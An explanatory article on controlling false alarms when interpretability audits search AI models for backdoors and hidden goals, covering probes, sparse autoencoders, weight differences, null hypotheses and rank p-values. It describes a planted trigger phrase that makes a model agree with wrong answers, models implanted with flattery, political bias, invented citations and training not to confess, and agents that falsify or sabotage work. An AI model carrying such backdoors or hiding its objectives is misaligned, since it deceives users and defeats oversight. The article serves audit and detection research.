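# Controlling false alarms in interpretability audits of AI models

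## What an interpretability audit looks for and what a false alarm is

An interpretability audit examines the inside of an AI model for signs of something its developers or users would not want there, such as a secret instruction or a hidden goal. The model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are matrices of numbers that are adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. When the model reads a prompt, it combines the text with these weights layer by layer. The intermediate numbers it computes are its activations, which change with the prompt. An auditor can study the weights or the activations.

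Most models are trained in more than one round. A developer first trains a base model on a very large body of text. The same developer, or someone else who has downloaded the base model, then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to teach it a task or a style. Organisations that take a model from somebody else can often see little or none of the data it was trained on, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) note in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI. Even the people who train a model specify how it learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to find out what models have learned.

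### Backdoors and misalignment

A backdoor is a behaviour that stays off until a particular input switches it on. Khilar (2026) gives a small example in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. A model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Khilar then adds training examples that begin with the words "Quartz ledger:" and in which the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. Afterwards the model still says that the capital of Peru is Lima, but if the prompt begins with those two words and the user suggests Quito, it agrees. The phrase is called the trigger, and the misbehaviour is called the payload. In a working backdoor of this design, the model agrees with the user on nearly every prompt that contains the trigger, while its accuracy on all other prompts stays at about 88%. To find the backdoor by asking the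 model questions, a tester would have to guess the phrase.

Misalignment is broader and vaguer. A misaligned model pursues aims, or has settled tendencies, that its developers did not intend. Misalignment may need no trigger, and it can arise without anyone planting it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a paper from Anthropic, defines an alignment audit as an investigation into whether a model has undesired objectives. An auditor can do this entirely by talking to the model. It becomes an interpretability audit when the auditor also examines the model's weights or activations, hoping to find signs of such objectives that don't show in its answers.

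### What the tools measure

A linear probe measures how closely a model's activations on an input resemble its activations on examples of a concept, such as deception. The auditor collects activations on examples labelled deceptive or honest and fits a logistic regression to them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this method as the simplest and most principled. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability.

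A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each set of activations as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a long fixed list. Each pattern is called a feature, and its coefficient measures how strongly it is present in those activations.

To compute a weight difference, the auditor subtracts the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model. The result shows exactly how fine-tuning changed the weights, and the auditor can compute it without running the suspicious model. Most of the change will concern the ordinary task, and any backdoor will be somewhere in the rest.

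All of these tools score sites, which are particular places in a model, such as a layer, a weight matrix, a feature, or a token (one of the word fragments that make up the model's vocabulary). The audit then reduces these scores to a statistic, a single number that is larger when the model looks more suspicious. When an audit covers thousands of sites, the largest score tends to be large even in a clean model.

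### One simple test, with numbers

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model favours one country in policy discussions. She writes 20 questions with two answers each, one of which favours the country. A neutral model would pick that answer with probability 1/2 on each question, independently of its other choices. The null hypothesis, which is the claim she is testing, is that the model is neutral. She decides in advance to raise an alarm if the model picks the answer favouring the country at least 15 times.

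If the null hypothesis is true, the count will usually be close to 10. The null distribution gives the probability of each possible count under that hypothesis, and it is easy to calculate in this case. A neutral model has a probability of 0.021 of reaching 15 or more. This is the p-value of a count of 15. A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Here, 0.021 is also the probability that her rule will flag a neutral model. Such a flag is a false alarm, also called a false positive or a Type I error.

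Now suppose the model is biased and picks the favoured answer three times in four. It then picks that answer at least 15 times with probability 0.62. This is the test's power, the probability that it flags a model with the defect. The test misses the defect the other 38% of the time. Raising the alarm threshold to 16 cuts false alarms to 0.6% but also cuts power to 41%, while lowering it to 14 raises false alarms to 5.8% and power to 79%. To reduce both kinds of error at once, she needs more or better questions.

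Real probes have the same tradeoff, and it is sometimes steeper. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe that detects falsification by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. With a threshold that gave false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs in which an agent had falsified something. With a threshold that lowered the false alarm rate to 1%, it caught 18.9%, about a third as many.

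People often misread a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to such misinterpretations. Suppose the auditor gives her 20 questions to 1,000 models, of which 10 have the bias. With the alarm at 15, she catches about 6 of the 10 but also flags about 20 of the 990 neutral models. Roughly three in four alarms are false, even though each has a p-value of 0.021 or less.

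### Why a score of 7 means nothing by itself

The null distribution in that test came from arithmetic, but nobody can work out on paper how active a sparse autoencoder feature should be in a clean model, or how much ordinary fine-tuning should change a weight matrix. An auditor therefore has to score some clean models to know whether a result is unusual. A score of 7 would be surprising if clean models of the same kind scored between 1 and 3, but expected if they scored between 5 and 9.

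Khilar ran into this problem. The method scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight difference acts on it, because a trigger token should stand out. But when Khilar ranked the tokens in two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same base model, the rankings had a correlation of +0.78. Most of what the raw score picked up came from the base model, not from any backdoor. Khilar therefore computed the same scores in a handful of clean fine-tunes and expressed each token's score as a number of standard deviations above the clean average. The method recovered nothing without this step, but with it "ledger", one of the four pieces into which the model splits the trigger phrase, ranked first out of 49,152 tokens.

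Scores from conversations with a model have the same weakness. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used an automated auditor to rate models for misaligned behaviour. They warn that its absolute scores are not meaningful because they depend on an arbitrary and deliberately hostile mix of prompts. Two harmless fine-tuned models in their study scored significantly worse than the Claude model Anthropic had released to the public.

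An early trial in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) shows what can happen when a backdoor scanner examines clean models without a reference model for comparison. The trial covered three backdoored models and five clean ones, and the scanner labelled all five clean models "suspicious" but none "backdoored". Whether these count as five false alarms or none depends on how the person who receives the verdict responds to a "suspicious" label.

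### What the two mistakes cost

A false alarm can hold up a release. In the study by Treutlein and colleagues, the human auditor wrote that he "would try hard to block broad deployment" of the models he had identified as saboteurs. He was right about those models, but the same verdict on a clean model would keep it from its users and send its developers looking for a fault that does not exist. If the model came from outside, the alarm also amounts to an accusation that somebody tampered with it.

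Over time, false alarms can also make people trust audits less. In other fields, designers of safety alarms tend to set thresholds very low to avoid misses, and most of the resulting alarms are false. Operators then trust the system less and respond later or not at all, which *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* discusses as the cry wolf phenomenon. In hospitals, according to the review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, staff who hear too many alarms sometimes turn down the volume or disable them. People who receive audit reports would probably behave similarly, in which case a high rate of false alarms would eventually cause them to miss real problems too.

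The direct harm from a miss depends on where the model is used. In an example from Reese and colleagues, an attacker poisons the training data of an AI system that detects network intrusions, and can then evade detection at will by hiding a trigger in his own traffic. Anthropic uses its existing models to write research code and generate training data for later ones, so if an audit missed a model that sabotages its work, that model could also damage its successors.

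The false alarm rate an auditor should accept therefore depends on what follows an alarm. A fairly high rate may be tolerable if the next step is another day of investigation, but not if it is a public accusation, and the auditor has to know the rate in both cases.

### How researchers usually score audit tools

Tests of interpretability audits mostly do not measure false alarms. One example is *AuditBench*, the largest public testbed, for which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations when asked for sources on AI safety. Each behaviour has four models, which combine two ways of implanting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

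An investigator agent, also a language model, then questions each of the 56 models and may use one extra tool. It submits up to ten guesses, and a run succeeds if any guess identifies the implanted behaviour. With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, in which a helper model writes many fragments of text for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, although on one model with a hidden scepticism about AI regulation they raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs.

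All 56 models have an implanted behaviour, and the agent is told so and urged to keep searching. The study uses the original Llama model as a baseline for how strongly each behaviour shows, but the agent never audits it. This is a reasonable design for finding out which tools help, which was the purpose, but it cannot give a false alarm rate. A success rate on defective models estimates only power, and a procedure that flags every model has a power of 100%. AuditBench prevents the agent from succeeding that way by requiring it to name the behaviour, but does not penalise nine wrong guesses submitted alongside a right one. Faced with a clean model, the agent with the 58.0% success rate might report nothing, or it might report ten quirks with supporting quotations. Theatter possibility is a concern because Sheshadri and colleagues found that when they altered activations to push models towards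 honesty, the models often admitted to misalignment that they did not have, and the agent pursued false leads.

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) tested how often an auditor reports a hidden quirk in a model that has none. The auditor was a language model that read answers from various models and was allowed to conclude that there was no quirk. With 50 answers from the original, quirk-free Llama model, it correctly found no quirk in 53% of trials under a neutral prompt and 49% under a prompt that encouraged honesty. Under a third prompt, which forbade the model to deny having a goal, the figure was 8%. In the other 92%, the auditor reported a quirk that nobody had implanted, typically a vague aim of maximising user engagement. Under that same prompt, and with only 20 answers, it identified at least the topic of the real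 behaviour in 80% of trials on AuditBench models. Given the false alarms, this auditor's verdict that a model has a hidden goal is almost no evidence by itself, though the details it describes may still be worth following up.

The defective models also need checking. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a screening of 13 AuditBench models from a second set, built on a smaller base model, Qwen3-14B. A model passed if it showed its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen3-14B did. Seven passed. An audit that finds nothing in one of the other six may not have missed much, so a low success rate can understate how well a tool detects defects.

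TrojAI's evaluators did run each backdoor detector on a withheld collection of both clean and poisoned models. They eventually settled on scoring detectors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector gains nothing on this measure by flagging everything. However, ROC-AUC does not determine where to put the threshold or measure how the detector performs when false alarms have to be rare. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* had a ROC-AUC of 0.979 out of a possible 1, but it missed four falsifying runs in five at the 1% setting.

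### One suspect and 19 clean fine-tunes

In a hypothetical audit, a company has downloaded a fine-tuned model and must decide whether to deploy it. This model, whose status is unknown, is the suspect model. The company also has 19 other fine-tunes of the same base model and believes they are clean. Each of these is a reference model, and together they are the reference set.

A sparse autoencoder trained on the base model gives the auditor 32,000 features. She uses the same features for all 20 models, so each feature in the suspect has a counterpart in every reference. She runs the models on identical prompts and scores each feature by how much more active it is than in the base model, which produces 640,000 scores. One feature in the suspect scores 7. Her null hypothesis is that the suspect came from the same process as the 19 references, and their scores are her only evidence of what to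 expect if that is true.

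## Choosing the null hypothesis: chance, random networks or clean models

A result is statistically significant if it would be surprising under some null hypothesis. Interpretability researchers use at least five null hypotheses, and a result can be very surprising under one and ordinary under another.

| Comparison | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | The method predicts no better than chance |
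| Shuffled labels | The labels have no connection with the activations |
| Networks with randomised weights | The method would score as well on a network that had learned nothing |
| The base model | Fine-tuning changed nothing at this site |
| Clean fine-tunes | The suspect came from the same process as the clean models |

### Guessing and shuffled labels

Chance is the right comparison when the null hypothesis implies chance performance, as in the test with 20 questions. For a probe, it is usually too weak a comparison. Suppose a probe uses a model's activations to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and gets 70% right. With enough reviews, that rules out luck. But the activations depend on the words in the review, so the probe may have learned only that "terrible" signals a negative review, which it could have learned from the text without the model.

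Shuffling the labels by itself adds little to a comparison with chance. The researcher reassigns the labels among the reviews at random, trains a new probe, and repeats this many times to get a null distribution, but these probes score close to chance on new reviews. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses a more demanding comparison. Its control task gives each distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word recurs, so a probe can do well only by memorising words. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on labelling parts of speech and 92.8% on the control task, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The hidden-layer probe's accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence about the language model, because that probe could have memorised most of the answers.

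Accuracy on a control task depends on the language model's activations as well as on the probe, although Hewitt and Liang meant the task to isolate what the probe can do alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on such a task drops substantially when the model has random weights.

### Probes on random networks

Another way to find out what a probe owes to the model is to destroy everything the model has learned and try again. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, turn this into a formal test. (The title refers to a brain scan in which a standard analysis found apparent activity in a dead fish.) The researcher applies a method to the trained network and records a statistic, such as a probe's accuracy. She then replaces the weights with random numbers, keeps the architecture, and runs the entire method again, which includes training a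 new probe. She does this B times. If k of the randomised networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 100 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. Adding one to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level for any number of randomised networks.

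Méloux and colleagues ran three experiments with 100 randomised networks each. In one, they trained linear probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. The probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer were they statistically distinguishable from probes on random networks. Probes can work on a random network because a random BERT still gives each token its own fixed vector, and its layers scramble these vectors without erasing the differences between them. The average over a sentence therefore still depends on the words in it, and a probe can learn which words tend to go with negative reviews.

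BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite this result. Its advantage over the random networks grew towards the later layers, and a test with more than the 1,000 sentences used here might detect it.

For parts of speech, accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, the only layers where it was significantly higher than in the random networks. The effects were also much smaller than they had looked against a simple baseline. The other layers still contain part-of-speech information. Much of it is already in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, and it remains after passing through random layers. The comparison therefore measures how much the trained layers add.

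The last experiment concerned a well-known claim that language models contain something like a map of the world. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Méloux and colleagues kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts, which is about 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones. The difference was still highly significant, at about 25 standard deviations by the final layers, because the random networks' scores hardly varied.

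Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, predicted the coordinates of places from static word vectors, which record which words tend to occur together and don't involve a language model. The predictions reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 reported for the much larger Llama-2 models. All of these scores look like evidence of an internal map if the baseline is guessing, but only the part above 0.59 still needs explaining if the baseline is word vectors. Barenholtz attributes most of that part to sorting places into the right country.

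### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders matter more to the audit in the running example, and they raise the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. Some versions had entirely random weights, and one kept the trained embeddings. As another control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of each token, so no token had a stable representation.

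They scored 100 features from each autoencoder for interpretability. A language model read passages in which a feature was active and wrote a short explanation. It then saw passages with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the marks were in the right places. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control with unstable tokens scored close to chance. The autoencoders also reproduced the activations of trained and random networks about equally well. In the smallest models, the random networks scored noticeably lower, so the metric can sometimes distinguish them from trained ones.

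The trained and untrained networks had different kinds of features. One feature in an untrained network responded to the word "trainers", whether the text was about gym staff, medical simulators or running shoes. One in the trained network responded to phrases about economic development. To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in the trained model but not in the randomised ones, whose features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. They conclude that a high average interpretability score is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders find something real in trained models, though they do not conclude that the autoencoders find nothing real.

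In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the language model. They fixed those parts at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 when single features had to identify concepts. So an auditor cannot infer from a good score on these metrics that an autoencoder learned the right features, even when the language model is trained.

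An interpretability method can pass a random control. The method in *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for meaning in single dimensions of a model's activations. It found none of the 175 features it looked for in randomised versions of a Qwen and a Gemma model, but it found 11 in a randomised Mistral model.

The opposite mistake is to choose a null distribution that almost no real effect could exceed. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested whether certain directions in a model's activations lie within a subspace associated with moral content. He compared them with random directions that had the same pattern of variation as the activations. But in one Qwen model a single dimension carries 59% of the variance, so nearly all the random directions point along it. The top 5% of them scored above 0.92 on a scale that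 ends at 1, so almost no real direction could look unusual in comparison. In OLMo-3, where no dimension dominates, the corresponding figure was 0.26. He recommends rescaling the dimensions first and also running a positive control, a case where the effect is known to exist. If the test misses the positive control, the auditor can't conclude anything from a non-significant result.

### The base model as the comparison

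An auditor can compare a fine-tuned model with its base model to isolate what fine-tuning changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports this comparison for 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects. For each, the researchers ran both versions on ordinary web text, averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens, and added a multiple of that difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote. The output then resembled the fine-tuning data. An AI agent with access to these results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

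But the traces were just as readable when the fine-tuning was harmless. One model was trained to express a love of cats, and its activation differences translated into tokens such as "cat" and "kitty". Another was trained to give reckless financial advice, and its differences translated into "stocks" and "investments". The comparison reveals the subject of the training, but an auditor cannot use it to judge whether a change of that size or kind is unusual, because every fine-tune differs from its base. A small difference doesn't show that the training was harmless either, because mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace.

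Comparisons between models can show differences that aren't real. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models together to find which features they share. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) reports that many features a crosscoder assigned only to the fine-tuned chat model were artefacts of how the crosscoder was trained, although some did belong to that model alone.

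### A learned feature may be perfectly normal

Randomised networks and clean fine-tunes are easy to confuse because both provide a set of models for comparison and a p-value. If a result beats the randomised networks, the method has detected something the model learned. But every useful model has learned a great deal, so a clean model should beat its randomised copies about as easily as a backdoored one does. An auditor who raised an alarm each time would flag almost every model.

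Suppose an auditor fits a probe to separate honest from deceptive statements in a suspect model, and it reaches a ROC-AUC of 0.95. She repeats the procedure on 100 randomised copies of the model, and none scores above 0.70. The p-value is (1 + 0)/(100 + 1) = 1/101, so she can be fairly confident that the model has learned something related to deception. She then repeats the procedure on nine clean fine-tunes of the same base model, and five score 0.95 or more. The p-value is now (1 + 5)/(9 + 1) = 0.60, so the suspect's score is not unusual. Any model that can follow a detective story probably needs to represent deception somehow, and the probe found that ability in the clean models too.

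The map of the world is a real finding that passes the test against random networks but would be useless as an alarm. The trained layers of Pythia-160M beat random layers by 25 standard deviations, but probes also recover coordinates from Llama-2, and nobody takes that as a sign of tampering.

"Different nulls answer different questions, and the choice should be reported," as Méloux and colleagues write. Most of the alternatives they list start from one network and randomise all of its weights or one block of them, rotate its activations, shuffle the labels, or go back to a partly trained checkpoint. None is a population of normally trained models, which is reasonable because they are testing whether an explanation reflects what a network computes, not whether the network is abnormal. Several of their controls take no more compute than running the model once, whereas each clean fine-tune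 takes a training run. An auditor short of time may therefore be tempted to use these controls to support a claim that a model is abnormal, which requires a comparison with clean models.

Khilar used clean fine-tunes for the null hypothesis and set the alarm threshold at the highest score among clean models held back for that purpose. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate still exceeded the threshold until Khilar rescaled the weight differences. Rejecting this null hypothesis therefore means that the suspect model was probably made differently from the reference models, possibly for a harmless reason such as a lower learning rate.

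For the feature that scored 7 in the suspect fine-tune, the 19 clean fine-tunes are the only useful null in the table. There are no labels to shuffle, and a feature's activity has no chance level. Randomising the suspect's weights would show only that the score depends on training, which was not in doubt. The score is already a difference from the base model, so comparing it with the base again adds nothing.

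### When several explanations fit equally well

Méloux and colleagues consider false discoveries in random networks the easier part of the problem. Their deeper objection is that a method may find a real effect in a trained network without determining what explains that effect, because several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. They call this non-identifiability and give a very small example.

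A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals X. A researcher who wants to know which part of the network is responsible switches B off, sees that the output is still correct, and concludes that A is responsible. If she had switched A off instead, she would have concluded that B was. The two explanations are equally simple, so she cannot choose between them by preferring the simpler one. She can settle the question by forcing A to 1 while X is 0. The output becomes 1, which would be impossible if only B mattered. Forcing B to 1 has the same effect, which rules out the explanation that only A matters and leaves the one that both do.

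A large network may have many candidate explanations, and nobody knows in advance which intervention will separate them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the candidates in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 subnetworks that did the task perfectly, and each could be read as a system of logic gates in 535.8 ways on average. In their wider experiments, no network had exactly one such reading.

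These are toy networks, and the numbers may not carry over to language models. Networks that had to learn several tasks at once allowed fewer interpretations, which gives some hope for models that do thousands of things. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. It reports a perfect match even for language models with random weights, on a grammatical task those models cannot do. Allowing only linear translations prevents this, but the conclusion then assumes that models store information linearly.

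No null distribution resolves non-identifiability. In the small example, "A produces the output" and "B produces the output" both predict the output perfectly, so they get the same statistic and the same p-value, however many reference models there are. One pragmatic reply is that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. An auditor can also limit her claim to the feature being far more active in the suspect model than in clean fine-tunes, which is true whatever the feature represents. The p-value applies to the activity, not to the feature's label. To call the feature a hidden goal, she would need experiments that rule out the other interpretations.

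## Exchangeability and the rank p-value

Comparing the suspect model with clean fine-tunes gives the auditor a list of scores, which she can turn into a p-value with a permutation test. Neuroimaging researchers have had this test since the 1990s, and Nichols and Holmes explain it in a primer, *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002).

### Relabelling brain scans

Suppose a researcher scans one person's brain four times. The person rests during scans 1 and 3 and taps her fingers during scans 2 and 4. At one voxel, a small cube of the brain image, the scanner records 10, 14, 11 and 17. The statistic is the mean of the tapping scans minus the mean of the resting scans, which is 15.5 − 10.5 = 5.

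Under the null hypothesis, tapping makes no difference at this voxel, so the labels "tapping" and "rest" are arbitrary, and the researcher can reassign them and recompute the statistic. There are six ways to label two of the four scans "tapping".

| Scans labelled "tapping" | Mean of "tapping" | Mean of "rest" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 (the real labelling) | 15.5 | 10.5 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 14 | 12 | 2 |
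| 1 and 4 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 12.5 | 13.5 | −1 |
| 1 and 2 | 12 | 14 | −2 |
| 1 and 3 | 10.5 | 15.5 | −5 |

The p-value is the share of labellings with a difference at least as large as the real one. Only the real labelling reaches 5, so p = 1/6, or about 0.17, the smallest p-value possible with four scans. Six scans, three of each kind, allow 20 labellings and a smallest p-value of 0.05. *PET Single-Subject Example*, part of the manual for SnPM, a program that runs these tests, uses 12 scans from a real finger-tapping experiment, which allow 924 labellings.

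The researcher did not have to assume that voxel readings follow a bell curve or any other known distribution, which makes the method attractive for audits.

### From scans to models

The test requires exchangeability, which *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) defines as the property that rearranging the data does not change their joint distribution. In an audit, let T₀ be the suspect's score and T₁, …, Tₙ the scores of the n reference models. The scores are exchangeable if swapping T₀ with any of the others leaves the joint distribution of all n + 1 unchanged. This must hold when the null hypothesis is true, and it usually fails when the suspect has a defect, which is why the test can detect one.

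Exchangeability is weaker than independence. As Winkler and colleagues point out, exchangeable data can depend on one another, provided the dependence is the same throughout. The 20 models in the running example all come from one base model, and some peculiarity of that base may raise all their scores. This doesn't invalidate the rank p-value, because it raises the suspect's score and the references' scores alike.

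In an audit, the label to reassign is "suspect". Any of the n + 1 models could carry it, so there are n + 1 labellings, and the p-value depends only on the suspect's rank:

p = (1 + number of references scoring at least as high as the suspect) / (n + 1).

To prove that this p-value is valid, let Rⱼ be the number of models, including j itself, that score at least Tⱼ. The suspect's p-value is then R₀/(n + 1). For any whole number k, at most k models have Rⱼ ≤ k. To see why, take the lowest-scoring of these models, or any one of the lowest if several tie. All of these models score at least as high as it does, so its R is at least the number of models in the group. Its R is also at most k, so the group has at most k models.

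If the scores are exchangeable, all n + 1 models are equally likely to have rank at most k. Their probabilities add up to the expected number of such models, which is at most k, so each probability is at most k/(n + 1). Since p = R₀/(n + 1), where R₀ is the suspect's rank, the probability that p ≤ k/(n + 1) is also at most k/(n + 1). An auditor who raises an alarm when p ≤ 0.05 will therefore flag a clean suspect at most 5% of the time.

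Without ties, exactly k models have Rⱼ ≤ k, so the suspect is equally likely to take each rank and the bound is an equality. Ties make the test more conservative. If two models share the top score, both have R = 2 and neither gets the smallest possible p-value. Breaking ties at random restores the equality, but then two auditors with the same scores can reach different conclusions.

Suppose the auditor in the running example had chosen this one feature before looking at any scores. The suspect scores 7 and all 19 references score lower, so the suspect ranks first among 20 models and p = (1 + 0)/20 = 0.05. A score of 70 would have given the same p-value. If one reference had also scored 7, p would be 0.10.

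### Why the formula adds one

The added one counts the suspect, which always scores at least as high as itself. Without it, if 1 of 20 references scores as high as the suspect, the p-value is 1/20. That fraction is an unbiased estimate of how often clean models score that high, but Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that using it as a p-value produces too many false alarms. They wrote the paper because they kept finding this calculation in published genetics research.

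Let b be the number of the m references that score at least as high as the suspect. If the suspect is clean, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m. With 20 references and an alarm threshold of 0.05, an auditor who uses b/m as the p-value raises an alarm when b is 0 or 1. These are two of 21 equally likely values, so the false alarm rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. If the auditor uses (b + 1)/(m + 1) instead, only b = 0 raises an alarm, and the rate is 1/21, or 4.8%.

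The uncorrected formula also gives p = 0 whenever the suspect ranks first, and no correction for multiple tests can fix this. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random relabellings for each. About 30 genes would get p = 0 even if no gene differed between the groups.

The table of four scans did not need the added 1 because its six rows already included the real labelling. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) makes the general point that the two formulas give the same result when the list includes the real labelling.

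Leaving other labellings off the list can also make the test invalid. Some researchers have used only "balanced" relabellings, which move exactly half of each group into the other. Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, repeat an earlier warning that this tends to produce far too many false positives. A balanced relabelling cancels the original difference between the groups, including any part that arose by chance, so the observed difference looks more unusual than it is. An auditor who ranks the suspect among all n + 1 models avoids this problem because her list includes every possible labelling.

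Machine-learning researchers call the same number a conformal p-value when they use it to detect outliers. They score a set of ordinary items for how unusual each one looks, score a new item the same way, and find its rank. The item is usually an image, a medical record or something similar, so ordinary examples are plentiful, whereas in an audit it is an entire model. The score can come from any algorithm, and a bad one reduces power without raising the false alarm rate. The guarantee on that rate is an average over possible reference sets, so a company whose 19 references all happen to score low will flag more than 5% of the clean models it later compares with them.

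### Scoring the suspect and the references alike

The proof assumes that the scores are exchangeable. Exchangeable models do not guarantee exchangeable scores, because an auditor can break the symmetry when she computes them. To preserve it, she has to score each reference model exactly as she would if it were the suspect.

Standardising scores can easily break exchangeability. Suppose an auditor standardises the suspect's scores against five references, as Khilar did with clean fine-tunes, and then uses the same average and standard deviation to standardise the references. She has applied the same formula to all six models, but only the references contributed to the average and standard deviation, so their scores are not exchangeable with the suspect's.

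Suppose the five references score 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 at some site. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is √5, so the highest reference has a z-score of (6 − 2)/√5 = 1.79. If that reference had scored 601, its z-score would still be 1.79, because the higher score would also have raised the mean and the standard deviation.

With n references, no reference can have a z-score above (n − 1)/√n. Let d be one reference's score minus the mean of all n references. These differences sum to zero, so the other n − 1 sum to −d, and their squares add up to at least d²/(n − 1), the total when they are all equal. All n squares then add up to at least d² + d²/(n − 1) = nd²/(n − 1). Dividing by n − 1 gives the variance, so the standard deviation is at least |d|√n/(n − 1), and the z-score is at most (n − 1)/√n. For five references this limit is 4/√5, about 1.79. The suspect's z-score has no such limit.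 If the references score 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, a suspect that scores 6 has a z-score of 10.7.

At a single site this does not affect the p-value, because subtracting the same number from all six scores and dividing by another leaves their order unchanged. It does affect the p-value when the audit combines sites, each with its own mean and standard deviation. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and the audit's statistic is the largest z-score over 50 independent sites. A clean suspect has about a 9% chance of exceeding 1.79, the references' limit, at any one site. Over 50 sites, it exceeds that limit at least once in 99% of audits, and so outranks all five references. The auditor therefore reports p = 1/6 almost every time, although a clean suspect should rank first in only one audit in six. With 19 references the limit rises to 18/√19, or 4.13, but a clean suspect will usually exceed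 that somewhere among 32,000 features.

One repair is leave-one-out scoring. The auditor standardises each of the six models against the mean and standard deviation of the other five, which include the suspect when she scores a reference. Another is to standardise every model against the mean and standard deviation of all six. The limit on a z-score is then 5/√6, or about 2.04, for every model, including the suspect. The two methods rank the models identically if the statistic is the largest z-score, because the same increasing function converts each model's pooled score at a site into its leave-one-out score. The rankings can differ if the statistic is an average over sites.

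Auditors also commonly leave the suspect out when standardising the references. Each reference is then compared with four models and the suspect with five, so the symmetry is only approximate and the proof no longer applies.

A third repair is to estimate the mean and standard deviation from some of the clean models and rank the suspect among the rest. This is simple and exact, but it leaves fewer models for the ranking. If the auditor in the running example used 10 of her 19 references to standardise, she could rank the suspect against only 9, and the smallest possible p-value would be 0.10.

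The same rule applies to everything else that goes into a score. The auditor trained her sparse autoencoder on the base model's activations, so it favours none of the 20 models. If she had trained it on the suspect's activations, its features would fit the suspect better than the references, and the suspect could stand out for that reason alone.

### Random assignment and mere assumption

Exchangeability can follow from how an experiment was run, or it can be an assumption about the world. Hemerik and Goeman illustrate the difference with two examples from the statistician Ronald Fisher.

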